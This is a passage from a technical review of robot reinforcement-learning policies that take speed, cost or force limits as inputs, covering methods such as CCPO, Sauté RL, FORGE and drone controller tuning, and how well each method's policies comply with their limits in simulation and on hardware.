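Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on simulated robots in two kinds of task. "Run" rewards a robot for moving fast between two boundaries and adds a cost when the robot crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed threshold. "Circle" rewards the robot for running in a circle that extends beyond a permitted region. They collected training data at budgets of 20, 40 and 60, then tested 13 budgets from 10 to 70, using five training seeds and 50 episodes per seed.

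Two baselines used Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG, two standard alternatives to PPO, and added the budget to the observations. Two others used PPO or its predecessor TRPO to train a separate policy for each training budget. For other budgets, they combined the two policies whose training budgets were nearest. For a budget of 30, they gave the policies for 20 and 40 equal weight. For 70, they extrapolated by giving the policy for 60 a weight of 1.5 and the policy for 40 a weight of −0.5.

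The table shows the average excess cost, which counts only cost above the budget.

| Task | CCPO | SAC with budget input | DDPG with budget input | PPO interpolation | TRPO interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 14.48 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 19.62 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 11.33 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
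| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 23.69 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the lowest excess on every task except Ant-Run, where TRPO interpolation kept much closer to the budget and earned only about 5% less reward. TRPO interpolation did badly on Drone-Run, where doubling the number of training budgets from three to six reduced its excess only from 47.97 to 30.20.

Splitting the Q functions seems to account for much of CCPO's advantage. Without the split, its excess rose from 0.23 to 3.28 on Drone-Run and from 3.13 to 10.66 on Ant-Run. Removing the step that fits the policy to many budgets raised the excess less, to 0.81 on Drone-Run and 3.51 on Ant-Run.

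The baselines in this comparison learned from only three budgets, whereas an ordinary conditioned policy is usually trained with a new budget drawn from the whole training range for each episode. The experiment therefore does not show that CCPO would beat a simple conditioned policy trained on the whole range. CCPO is most attractive when collecting data at many budgets is difficult.

An average excess of 0.23 also doesn't determine the violation rate. In the Run tasks, part of the cost may come from crossing boundaries, so the figure can't be attributed to speeding alone.

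### Giving the policy its remaining budget

A policy that receives only the initial budget has no direct measure of how much has been used. Suppose a robot with a budget of 20 violations reaches a stretch where speeding for 15 steps would earn a large reward. Speeding there would stay within the budget after 3 earlier violations but not after 12, even if the robot's position and speed were the same. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) uses a similar example to argue that a policy needs both the state and the remaining budget as inputs.

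Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply this idea to keep every episode within its budget. In their experiments, the policy receives the remaining fraction of the budget, z, which starts at 1 and changes at each step:

z_{t+1} = z_t − C_t / d

Here z is the fraction of the budget that remains, C_t is the cost at step t, and d is the initial budget. The policy receives its normal task reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty n at every step instead once z is negative. With a budget of 20, each step above the speed limit lowers z by 0.05, so the 21st such step makes z negative for the rest of the episode. The method makes these changes in the simulated environment, so it works with PPO and many other training algorithms.

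Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy of finite total cost stays within the budget with probability one. If random disturbances can always push the robot over budget, no such policy exists. In practice, the penalty must be finite. As it grows, the best achievable score approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem, but this does not guarantee that a trained network stays within the budget.

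Exceeding the budget near the end of an episode adds little penalty, because few steps remain to be penalised. Once the budget is used up, every action receives the same penalty, which therefore does not discourage further violations. As a result, the policy may exceed the budget rarely but by a large amount.

The experiments used five training seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. On a pendulum that had to swing up while limiting its time near an unsafe angle, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC kept every episode within a budget of 30. Because each algorithm was tested on only 500 episodes, its true violation rate could still be about 0.6%. The Lagrangian versions and constrained policy optimisation all exceeded the budget in some episodes.

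In one navigation task, the limit was 20 steps in an unsafe region. The Lagrangian version of TRPO, which applies the limit to the average over episodes, averaged 19.2 unsafe steps during training, but at least a tenth of its episodes had 52 or more. Sauté TRPO, which applies the limit to every episode, averaged 0.19, and at least 99% of its episodes had none. The few episodes with any unsafe steps must therefore have averaged at least 19. In separate tests after training, a few Sauté episodes exceeded the limit, and the policy sometimes did worse at the task in order to stay safe.

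Sootla and colleagues also trained one set of policies on a double pendulum with budgets drawn uniformly from 5 to 100. At budgets of 40 and 80, these policies complied better than policies trained only at 60, which exceeded the new budgets in some episodes. When they removed z from the observation, the policy left part of its budget unused and performed the task worse. When they removed the penalty, the policy behaved much like an unconstrained one. As with a physical limit, the input helps the policy plan, but the penalty makes it comply.

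Choosing the penalty n still takes some care. On the same task, raising n from 0 to 100 led to fewer extreme costs, but 10,000 and 100,000 led to more, probably because of numerical problems. Sootla and colleagues did not address multiple constraints or prevent violations during training. None of these tasks involved a limit on joint speed or contact force.

### When chance uses up the budget

Random events can make it impossible for a robot to stay within its exact remaining allowance. Suppose the robot has 10 units of violation left, and its next action uses none but leads with equal probability to a state that requires at least 4 more units or one that requires at least 16. The expected minimum is 10, so the action looks acceptable. But if the robot ends up in the second state, it will exceed its allowance whatever it does next.

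Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, handle this by adjusting the budget after each outcome. In the example, their rule sets the new budget to 4 in the lucky state and 16 in the unlucky one, so the policy always has a permissible action and the average stays at 10. They prove that a policy restricted to these actions meets its expected-cost budget, assuming exact knowledge of the lowest achievable future costs. However, an unlucky episode can incur a cost of 16 even though the operator set a budget of 10.

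### Learning from recorded runs

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues learns from recorded data instead of trial and error. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. During training, it predicts each recorded action from recent states and actions and from the total reward and cost accumulated over the rest of the run. At deployment, the operator replaces these two totals with a desired reward and cost.

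Liu and colleagues found that simply adding a target cost hardly ensured safety, so they changed the training method to improve compliance. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of training teaches the network to match the target cost, although a constraint only requires it to stay below the target. A target speed has the same drawback when an operator needs a maximum speed.

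The recorded runs must also include the combination of reward and cost that the operator requests. Bai and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the smallest probability that a recorded run matches the request. If only one run in 1,000 matches, the bound is about 84 times as large as when one in ten does. An operator who requests high reward at very low cost may therefore get neither if few recorded runs combine the two.

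In tests by Brahmanage and Kumar, CDT's average cost was 1%, 61% and 96% of the budget on three simulated speed-limit tasks, and 168% on a navigation task called PointButton1. Each figure averages results at three budgets, which can hide failures at the tightest one. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports results for tight and loose budgets separately. On PointButton1, CDT's average cost was 1.9 times the loosest budget and 9.6 times the tightest.

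### Compliance in individual episodes

Recent methods often still define success by expected cost, even when the policy receives its remaining budget as input. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that adapts to new tasks from its history of earlier episodes, which it also takes as input. The policy acts more cautiously when its budget is lower. The constraint applies to each test episode separately, but it limits only that episode's expected cost.

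Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy given a budget may still choose actions that exceed it. They add a check that compares each candidate action's predicted future cost with the remaining budget and makes over-budget actions less likely. In the default version these actions remain possible, and one predicted to exceed the budget by 3 units keeps about 5% of its original weight. The budget violations that still occurred in their tests were mostly at budgets near zero.

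In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested a version of Sauté on a navigation task with a cost budget of 25. They trained it once with each of four combinations of budget and penalty settings, then measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. This average exceeded the budget in all four runs. Stronger constraints mostly made the robot abandon its task without bringing the average below about 130. The layout of hazards changed in every episode, which made the task harder than Sootla and colleagues' navigation test, where the unsafe region was fixed.

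Speed limits were easier to meet. One of Tetteh and Fleming's methods, which does not take the budget as an input, stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on the half-cheetah and in 99.5% on a two-legged walker. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and one of the five walker policies they trained failed the worst-tenth test. They did not test Sauté on the speed-limit tasks, so these results don't show how reliably a policy with a budget input would comply there.

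A budget input makes it easy to leave a margin, since the operator could try one by entering a budget below the real allowance, without retraining, and then check the violations in individual episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested such a margin by training Lagrangian policies with budgets of 10 or 5 and evaluating them against the full allowance of 25. With SAC, the worst tenth of episodes met the allowance on both speed-limit tasks they tried. With PPO, it did so on one task but not on the half-cheetah. Each result comes from a single training run.

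## A controlled test of whether a policy obeys its limit input

A conditioned policy can score well without using its limit input. It may be cautious enough to satisfy most limits anyway, or the tests may include too few tight limits to reveal the problem. He and Deng (2026) check for this in the insertion study mentioned earlier, *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, by comparing a policy that receives a force limit with an otherwise identical one that does not. Fixed code enforces a second limit on the same robot.

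### A force limit and a gain range

In the simulation, a Franka Research 3 arm pushes a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees, and a compliant sleeve inside the hole resists it. Each training episode has a maximum force along the hole's axis, drawn from 6.5 to 9.0 N, and a permitted range for the controller's gain (1,400–1,500, 1,500–1,600 or 1,600–1,700). Friction also varies between episodes, but the policy receives no measurement of it.

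A fixed program supplies the basic insertion motion. The policy, trained with PPO, acts sixty times a second, adding position corrections of up to 0.5 mm per axis and small rotations. It also requests a gain and an advance rate, which can be 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal 15 mm/s. Its 35 inputs include the force limit, the contact force and the gain currently applied, but not the minimum or maximum permitted gain.

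An execution layer turns the requested gain into the applied one:

1. It replaces a request outside the permitted range with the nearest end of the range.
2. It limits the change from the previous gain to about 47 units per decision.
3. It applies the permitted range again.

If the range is 1,400–1,500, a request for 1,550 becomes 1,500. If the range then switches to 1,600–1,700 while the gain is 1,450, the second step alone would allow only 1,497, so the third step raises the gain to 1,600 immediately. The policy cannot put the gain outside its range, even if the network is untrained.

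The system has no such step for force, because contact force is not a number that the software sends. As with the robot hand described earlier, the push grows with the gap between the target and measured positions. With an effective mass of 4 kg and a gain of 1,500, a gap of 1 mm produces 4 × 1,500 × 0.001 = 6 N, and a gap of 1.5 mm produces 9 N at the same gain. The policy therefore has to learn to keep the gap small, mainly by advancing more slowly when the peg meets resistance. (The simulation does stop at 75 N, but only to rule out unreasonable states.)

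The reward discourages forces near the limit with two squared hinge penalties, which start at 80% and 90% of the limit. At the limit, each subtracts 1 per decision, so a twentieth of a second there subtracts more than the bonus of 5 for completing the insertion. Both penalties measure force as a fraction of the limit, so a 5% excess brings the same penalty at a 6.5 N limit as at a 9.0 N limit. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which a squared hinge is too weak at tight limits.

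### Average scores with and without the input

He and Deng trained each type of policy from five random seeds. They tested the trained policies at three force limits, three gain ranges and four friction levels, in 5,760 episodes per type. An episode counts as a compliant success only if the peg reaches its final position, the force stays within the limit at every simulation step, and the gain stays within its range.

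| Controller | Compliant success | Completed insertion | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the force limit as input | 85.8% | 96.5% | 6.69 N |
| Same policy without the force limit | 82.4% | 95.1% | 6.76 N |
| Policy with the gain range as input, but no force limit | 89.3% | 95.3% | 6.56 N |
| Policy with both inputs and a different force penalty | 73.6% | 93.8% | 6.95 N |
| Fixed gain in the middle of the range, no learning | 50.1% | 69.7% | 7.14 N |

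The gain never left its range, so every completed insertion that did not count as a success must have exceeded the force limit. This happened in at least 10.7% of episodes for the policy with the force-limit input and at least 12.7% for the policy without that input.

The input seems to have made little difference to the average score. The standard deviation between seeds was about 7 percentage points for both policies, twice the gap between their averages. The statistical tests used only the harder conditions, with limits of 7.5 N or less and higher friction. There, the policy with the input scored 72.3% and the one without it 66.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage over the fixed-gain controller, which scored 19.3%, was significant.

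A comparison with five seeds can easily miss a real difference. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the chance of such errors depends on the number of seeds. In one noisy simulated environment, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimated that a comparison would detect a 1.5-fold difference between methods 33% of the time with five seeds and 84% of the time with 15.

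More seeds would make the average more precise, but it would still be a poor measure of whether the policy uses the limit. Suppose the limit has no effect on a policy's behavior, and its peak force varies around 6.7 N with a standard deviation of 0.5 N. The policy complies in about 34% of episodes at a limit of 6.5 N, 95% at 7.5 N and nearly 100% at 9.0 N. These rates average 76%, and they rise only because a looser limit is easier to meet.

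The policy with the best average in the table never received the force limit, and He and Deng found it uniformly conservative. An engineer who chose a controller by this average would get one that can't push harder when a stronger part allows it.

### Sweeping the limit

He and Deng froze the trained policies and ran them at 11 force limits from 6.5 to 9.0 N, holding friction and the gain range constant. They recorded each policy's advance-rate output during contact, before the controller processed it. This output ranges from −1 (slowest) to 1 (fastest).

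When the policy received the force limit as an input, its request rose by an average of 0.282 for each newton added to the limit. The slope was positive for all five seeds, ranging from 0.203 to 0.368. Without the input, the average slope was 0.00014. Over the whole training range, a slope of 0.282 raises the request by about 0.7, which corresponds to advancing about 5 mm/s faster.

A paired t-test on the difference gave p = 0.0008. A sign-flip test makes fewer assumptions, but it compares the result with only the 32 possible ways of flipping the signs of the five differences. Its smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. This hardly matters here because the slopes are so far apart, but detecting a subtler effect would need more seeds.

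The flat line without the limit input is expected. In this simulation, the force limit otherwise affects only the scoring, so a frozen policy can respond to it only through its input. The result confirms that no other input revealed the limit. The comparison also measures how much the learned response helps when the limit is tight.

At 6.5 N, the policy with the input achieved compliant success in 36.9% of episodes (59 of 160), compared with 3.1% (5 of 160) for the policy without it. Both policies still completed the insertion, so the difference comes from the force they applied. The gap was 33.8 percentage points at 6.5 N, but only 3.4 when averaged over all conditions.

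The same figures show that the better policy responded to the limit without reliably obeying it. At the tightest limit in its training range, it still broke the limit in most episodes, even though He and Deng had sampled limits between 6.5 and 7.0 N for 40% of training episodes. The driving policies discussed earlier lacked this extra training at tight limits.

### Where compliance ended

He and Deng also tested the policy that receives the force limit as an input at limits outside its training range. At limits from 9.25 to 10 N, compliant success stayed above 98%. This alone is weak evidence of generalisation, because any policy can meet looser limits more easily. The requested advance rate also kept rising with the limit, which is better evidence.

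Compliance fell sharply below the training range, reaching zero at a limit of 5.5 N, although the policy requested a slower advance and still completed most insertions. He and Deng conclude that limits below about 6.25 N are not feasible for this task and controller. Part of the cause may be outside the policy's control, because during one phase of contact the basic program makes a fixed probing movement and the policy can change only the gain. If that movement alone pushes with more than 5.5 N, a slower advance elsewhere can't prevent a violation.

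Changes in the physics reduced compliance even at familiar force limits. The table gives compliant success averaged over the three force limits and three gain ranges.

| Change from training | With the force-limit input | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Lower friction (coefficient 0.45) | 100% | 100% |
| Contact 25% softer | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Sensor noise | 94.4% | 91.5% |
| Hole position varied twice as much | 84.6% | 82.6% |
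| Contact 25% stiffer | 32.5% | 29.3% |
| Higher friction (coefficient 1.25) | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Most demanding changes combined | 0% | 0% |

Training covered friction coefficients from 0.60 to 1.10, so 1.25 is only slightly outside the range. The force-limit input made little difference to any of these averages. It contains no information about friction or stiffness, which the policy has to infer from how the peg moves and how hard it pushes back. The gain stayed within its permitted range in all of these tests because the execution layer does not depend on the physics of the contact.

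### What the reward had already specified

The rise in the advance rate is not entirely something the policy worked out for itself. Besides the two force penalties, the reward contains a target for the requested rate during contact:

target = 1 − 2 · (F / F_max) + 0.75 · b

Here F is the root-mean-square contact force since the last decision, F_max is the limit, and b rises from −1 at a limit of 6.5 N to 1 at 9.0 N. The target is clipped to between −1 and 1, and the reward falls as the request moves away from it. When the contact force is half the limit, the target rises from −0.75 at 6.5 N to 0.75 at 9.0 N, or 0.6 per newton. The measured slope, 0.282, is about half that.

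The experiment therefore shows that the policy learned to use its input in the way it was rewarded for, but not that a force penalty alone would have taught it to slow down at tighter limits. To test that, He and Deng could remove the last term from the target and repeat the sweep. Their comparison policy with a different force penalty might have provided some evidence, but they did not include it in the sweep.

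A target of this kind is a reasonable way to train a controller if an engineer only wants it to adapt to the limit. The engineer has to know in advance which behaviour should change and in which direction. This is easy for an advance rate but harder for, say, a humanoid that could reduce its contact force by changing its posture, speed or timing.

### The missing hardware trial

The study used only simulation. The simulator supplied the hole's exact position and measured the force between peg and hole separately from the grip force. A wrist sensor on a real robot would not separate the two forces as cleanly.

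Simulated contact forces can also be far from real ones. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent the same three-tap command to a simulated robot finger and a real one with matching gains. The two force traces differed by 5.3 N (root mean square), about twice the width of He and Deng's training range. This test used one finger, one movement and a different simulator, so it does not predict the error for a peg in a hole. *LABIT* (2026), a benchmark for industrial assembly, attributes such differences partly to small errors in the position and grip of the parts, and partly to estimated stiffness and friction values. It found that simulation still reproduced the timing and rough size of contact forces. Rough agreement might not be enough for He and Deng's policy, since a 25% increase in stiffness cut compliant success to about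 a third.

Other policies that take a force limit as input have run on hardware, including the assembly policies in *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024). *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports how far one such policy overshot its limit. The policy was trained to make a humanoid hug people and handle fragile objects. During training, the force limit changed every five seconds and ranged from 5 to 15 N. The reward encouraged the robot to move like a simulated spring whose pull could not exceed the limit. A separate penalty for excessive contact force applied only from 10 N above the limit.

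On a real Unitree G1, the force needed to move the robot's arm roughly matched the limit the user set. The force occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 N, which Lu and colleagues attribute to differences between simulation and reality. That may be acceptable for a hug, but in a peg task with a limit of 6.5 N it would exceed the limit by 15% to 46%. They compared their policy with policies trained in other ways, but not with an identical policy that lacked the limit input, so their trial does not isolate the effect of the input.

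### A protocol for other conditioned policies

He and Deng's method would work for a limit on speed, thrust or acceleration as well:

1. At each step, log the limit, the policy's raw request, the command after any execution layer, and the physical response.
2. Freeze the policy and sweep the limit across the training range and a little beyond, with the same starting conditions at each value.
3. Train the same policy without the limit input, with several seeds, and repeat the sweep.
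4. Report the violation rate at each limit instead of a single average.

The logs then indicate what produced a change in the results. The table assumes that the tester tightens the limit.

| Raw request | Applied command | Physical response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Falls within the limit | The policy has learned to comply |
| Falls | Falls | Still exceeds the limit | The policy responds, but too weakly for the task or physics |
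| Unchanged | Falls | Falls | The execution layer produces the change |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only the scoring has changed |

He and Deng's gain results show why the policy's raw request should be recorded separately from the applied gain. The policy requested a gain near 1,550 whatever the permitted range was, and the execution layer moved that request to the nearest permitted value. The applied gain therefore moved up and down with the range, and someone who saw only the applied gain could conclude that the policy had learned to adjust it. When the researchers replaced the policy's request with a constant 1,550 and kept the execution layer, compliant success in the harder conditions fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

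A tester can check whether a policy uses an input by freezing the policy and changing the input's value. Removing the input would mean training new policies, which would differ from the original in other ways too. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the input for simulated robots that receive a direction of travel in a maze. Reversing the direction cut success from 45.8% to 0.2%, so the policies clearly relied on it. To test a force limit the same way, a tester could give the policy a value of 9.0 N while scoring it against 6.5 N. Because the scoring stays the same, any change in compliance must come from the policy's behaviour.

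Testing a policy at only one input value can be misleading. Lee (2026), in *How Force Enters Matters*, studied a real robot that lowers a suction cup onto cases of battery cells and should stop on contact. Its policy learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, and its input was the measured force rather than a force limit. In all three attempts, the robot kept pressing until a separate safety system stopped it at 15 N. To find out how the policy used its force input, Lee froze the policy and substituted readings of 8, 10 and 12 N. The policy cancelled 36% of its downward motion at 8 N but only 28% at 12 N. A version that received the force through a FiLM layer, the design also used for the drone's thrust setting, cancelled 31% at 8 N and 115% at 12 N, so at 12 N it backed away. A test at 8 N alone would have favoured the first policy, even though its response weakened as the force grew.

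**The test needs states where the limit matters.** A policy can also meet its compliance target because the target is easy. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained a game-playing policy to follow commands. Each command had its own multiplier and a target success rate of 80%. In training, the attack command reached 79% and the command to build heavy units reached 75%. They then froze the policy and issued different commands from the same point in the game. The heavy-unit command raised the share of heavy units among new units from 0% to 100%, but the attack command did not move the army forward. In training, the attack command had mostly come up when its criterion was easy to satisfy.

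Likewise, a violation rate of zero is not evidence that the policy obeys its limit input if the speed limit rarely restricts the robot, so the sweep should include limits below the speed that the robot would choose without one. For the drone with the adjustable thrust limit, the policy requests thrust directly, so logging its raw requests at each setting would provide the violation rates that Bauersfeld and colleagues' lap times could not.

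## Changing the limit after training

Sometimes nobody knows the right value for a limit until the robot has tried the task. A plastic buckle, for example, might need 10 N to close, or 20 N. An engineer or a program can tune a parameter after training, without changing the policy's network. The robot performs the task with one value, and the tuner uses the measured result to choose the next. The parameter can be a limit that a conditioned policy takes as input, a gain in the low-level controller, or a weight in a planning program.

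If a controller enforces the limit and the search only adjusts how the robot behaves within it, a badly chosen value makes the robot slow or clumsy. A bad value can break a part or hurt someone if the search changes the limit itself, or if only the policy's training keeps the robot within it.

### An adjustable force threshold

FORGE, a method that Noseworthy and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy in simulation to assemble parts with a Franka arm. The estimated position of the fixed part can be wrong by up to 5 mm, so the arm has to search by touch. Fifteen times a second, the policy sends a target position to a spring-like controller. One of its inputs is a force threshold F_th, and the reward subtracts

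β · max(0, ‖F‖ − F_th)

where ‖F‖ is the size of the contact force. This is a linear hinge penalty that starts at the adjustable limit. Its weight β is 0.2 per newton for inserting a peg and 0.05 for meshing gears and threading nuts. For these three tasks, the training range was 5 to 10 N.

Real parts and robots behave differently from simulated ones, so training varies the mass and friction of the parts. It also varies the controller's gain and the largest gap allowed between the target and measured positions. The gain and this gap together determine the largest force the controller can command, which ranges from 6.4 to 20 N. To imitate friction in the joints, the simulator ignores commanded forces below a random threshold of up to 5 N. The policy does not observe any of these settings and has to rely on the measured force to avoid pushing too hard.

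The policy also learns to recognise success. An extra output between 0 and 1 estimates whether the task is complete, and training subtracts the difference between this estimate and the truth, which the simulator knows. On a real robot, where a threaded nut and a loose one differ in height by a fraction of a millimetre, this output replaces a human inspector. It also makes automatic tuning possible:

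1. Set the threshold to 7.5 N.
2. Run the policy until it predicts success or time runs out.
3. If time runs out, raise the threshold by 5 N and try again.

Noseworthy and colleagues tested this procedure on a real snap-fit buckle that needed 15 N to close. The thresholds for the three attempts were 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 N, so a policy that stayed within them should have closed the buckle only on the third. The arm closed it in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt and once on the second. The policy also classified 27 of the 29 attempts correctly as successes or failures. Both errors were successful insertions classified as failures.

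In the trial that succeeded early, either the policy pushed with about 15 N, above its 12.5 N threshold, or the buckle needed less force that time. The researchers note that the required force can change with use. They take the other nine trials as evidence that the policy generally respected its threshold, but this evidence is coarse because the buckle would also have stayed open if the policy had pushed with 14 N at a threshold of 7.5 N.

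The trials also started from a fixed position with no added position error. When the researchers varied the starting position and started each attempt with a threshold high enough to close the buckle, the arm closed it in only six of ten attempts, because the part slipped in the gripper. A single threshold can't suit the whole task, because a low force is safer until the parts line up and the buckle then needs a high force to close.

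### Average force and peak force

FORGE's main hardware test measured contact forces directly. The arm inserted an 8 mm peg in 45 trials for each method, with position errors of up to 5 mm. The table compares FORGE with versions trained without the force penalty and with IndustReal, an earlier method whose policies do not observe force.

| Policy | Success | Mean force | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
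| FORGE, medium gain | 84% | 5.51 N | 12.84 N |
| No force penalty, medium gain | 71% | 10.66 N | 16.58 N |
| No force penalty, low gain | 64% | 6.94 N | 11.94 N |
| IndustReal | 82% | 9.45 N | 21.15 N |

Noseworthy and colleagues do not give the threshold for these trials. If they chose one from the training range, it was at most 10 N, and the average peak exceeded it by at least 2.84 N. The standard error implies that peaks had a standard deviation of about 2.5 N across trials, so roughly seven trials in eight would have exceeded even 10 N.

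The paper does give a threshold of 7.5 N for a separate test of 180 peg insertions, which compared FORGE with other methods at five controller gains. It concludes that FORGE stays within its threshold at these gains, but its graph shows the mean force in each trial. A trial can have a mean well below 7.5 N and a peak well above it, as in the table, and the peak matters more for a brittle part. The test therefore supports only the narrower claim that the policy adapts its average force to a stiffer or softer controller.

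At the same gain, the penalty still reduced the average peak force by nearly 4 N and raised the success rate. Without the penalty, lowering the gain reduced the peak slightly further, but more insertions failed.

Later hardware results show the same gap between average and peak force. In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Nguyen, Kim and Lee, 2026), an insertion policy based on FORGE receives a threshold of 10 N and sends its commands to a second learned policy, which adjusts the joint targets when the arm meets resistance. The team ran 450 insertions into holes with 0.02 or 0.1 mm of clearance and estimated forces from the motor currents. The mean force in each of the nine test conditions was between 4.8 and 7.6 N, but the highest peak in each was between 20.7 and 40.0 N, more than twice the threshold. With a conventional position controller in place of the second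 policy, the highest peak was 73.9 N.

### Searches that loosen the limit after a failure

FORGE's tuning rule responds to every failure with more force. That is reasonable for a buckle that needs 15 N, but a part can also fail to go in because it is crooked, misplaced or slipping. When the buckle slipped in the gripper, more force would probably have made it slip further. The rule is even less suitable for nuts, because threading can fail when the force is too high, as Noseworthy and colleagues warn. Their policy also failed to detect about a quarter of its successful threadings, and in those cases an automatic rule would have made the robot push harder on a nut that was already in place.

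Such errors add up if the raised threshold carries over to the next part. The peg policy failed in 16% of trials, although a peg with clearance needs little force. If that failure rate persisted and every failure raised the threshold by 5 N, the threshold would rise by about 80 N over 100 pegs. In the buckle test, each trial began with the threshold back at 7.5 N and had at most three attempts, which prevented this buildup.

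*FORGE-plus* (Rah and Oh, 2026) studies force limits for parts that can break. In its simulation, a robot pushes a plastic gear onto a shaft, and each gear has a hidden breaking force, which averages 38 N. Before the robot starts, a language model reads a description of the part and sets a force ceiling of about 10 N. The policy receives this ceiling as an input, and fixed code keeps the commanded force below it. The paper compares this ceiling with three others in about 200 episodes each.

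| Force ceiling | Inserted | Broken | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N, from the part's description | 100% | 0% | 14.9 N |
| About 33 N, set 5 N below each gear's breaking force | 50% | 50% | 33.9 N |
| 60 N for every part | 0% | 100% | 34.6 N |
| 120 N | 0% | 0% | No contact |

A ceiling just below the breaking force might seem ideal, but it broke half the gears. The code limits the command, and the contact force can overshoot it. The highest twentieth of the peaks at this ceiling lay between 45 and 54 N. The 10 N ceiling worked because it left room for the overshoot, although the average contact force also peaked about 50% above it. At 120 N, the input was so far outside the training range that the robot never lowered the gear to the shaft. (The peaks recorded at 60 N are probably too low, since every gear broke although the average peak was below the average breaking force.)

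Rah and Oh then made the gear slip in the gripper and tilt by 7 to 10 degrees, too far to slide onto the shaft. One recovery rule raised the force limit by 25% after each failed attempt. Five such increases raise a 10 N limit to 30.5 N, and a 50% overshoot would bring the contact force to about 46 N. With a Franka gripper, the robot following this rule broke 24 of 25 gears and inserted one. With another gripper, it neither broke nor inserted any, because the tilted gear never took the load.

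The alternative kept the limit fixed. After a failure, the language model read a short summary of the contact forces and chose a manoeuvre, such as putting the gear down and gripping it again. The robot inserted 64% of the gears this way with the Franka gripper and 40% with the other. It still broke 3 of 25 gears with each gripper, because it pressed harder on its second try than in an undisturbed insertion.

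The study ran entirely in simulation and represented a part's strength with a single number. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026), which reuses FORGE's three original tasks, also points out that FORGE-plus removes the errors in part position that FORGE was designed to handle. The breakage rates may therefore not carry over to a factory, but the 25% rule is flawed regardless of those rates because it does not check whether a lack of force caused the failure.

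A safer search has an upper bound that the search cannot change. An engineer sets this bound from the strength of the part or the rating of the robot. If the robot still fails at the bound, the program should report a failed task. The engineer also has to measure the overshoot and leave a margin for it when setting the bound.

### Tuning a controller that keeps the limits itself

Another form of tuning leaves the limits alone and changes how a controller balances its goals. It suits model-predictive controllers, because their limits are explicit constraints in each short plan. For a racing drone, a simplified version of the planning problem is to minimise

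Σ ( q_l · e_l² + q_c · e_c² − μ · v )

subject to f_min ≤ f ≤ f_max for the thrust f of each rotor. Here e_l and e_c are the drone's position errors along and across a reference path, and v is its speed of progress along that path. The weights q_l, q_c and μ determine how closely the drone follows the path and how much it hurries. A tuning algorithm can change these weights as it likes, and the planner will still reject any command above f_max.

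Learning can supply other numbers that the planner needs. Song and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Policy Search for Model Predictive Control with Application to Agile Drone Flight*, trained a network to choose when a drone should pass through moving gates. The model predictive controller then computed how to reach the gates at those times within its constraints.

Romero, Govil and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Likelihood for Controller Tuning*, applied a similar search to the weights themselves. A track with seven gates had 18 settings, four general ones and two for each gate, which made the drone follow the path more closely near the gate. Their method keeps a bell curve for each setting and repeats three steps:

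1. Draw 16 sets of values from the bell curves.
2. Simulate two laps with each set and score it on lap time and accuracy at the gates.
3. Refit the bell curves, giving each set a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

On the real drone, the best lap time fell from 5.8 seconds with an expert's settings to 5.29 seconds, and the top speed rose from 60 to 75 km/h. In the more accurate of two simulators, 90% of the settings drawn from the final bell curves completed this track without missing a gate, and all of them completed a second track with 30 settings. The expert never found collision-free settings for the second track.

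The top speed rose by a quarter even though the search could change only the weights. A search that rewards short laps will use any speed the constraints allow. If 70 km/h had been a safety limit, it would have had to be a separate constraint.

The gates appeared only in the weights and were not constraints either, so a badly tuned controller could obey its thrust limits and still fly into a gate. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) added a constraint that keeps the drone inside a tunnel through the gates. They tuned eight remaining settings with Bayesian optimisation, which models statistically how the settings affect the score and uses that model to pick the next values to try. They also used Bayesian optimisation to tune the older controller, and compared both controllers with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

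| Controller | Tuning runs without a gate collision | Real lap time | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates only in the weights | 53–70% | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| Tunnel constraint | 99.5–100% | 5.41 s | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning policy | – | 5.35 s | 85% |

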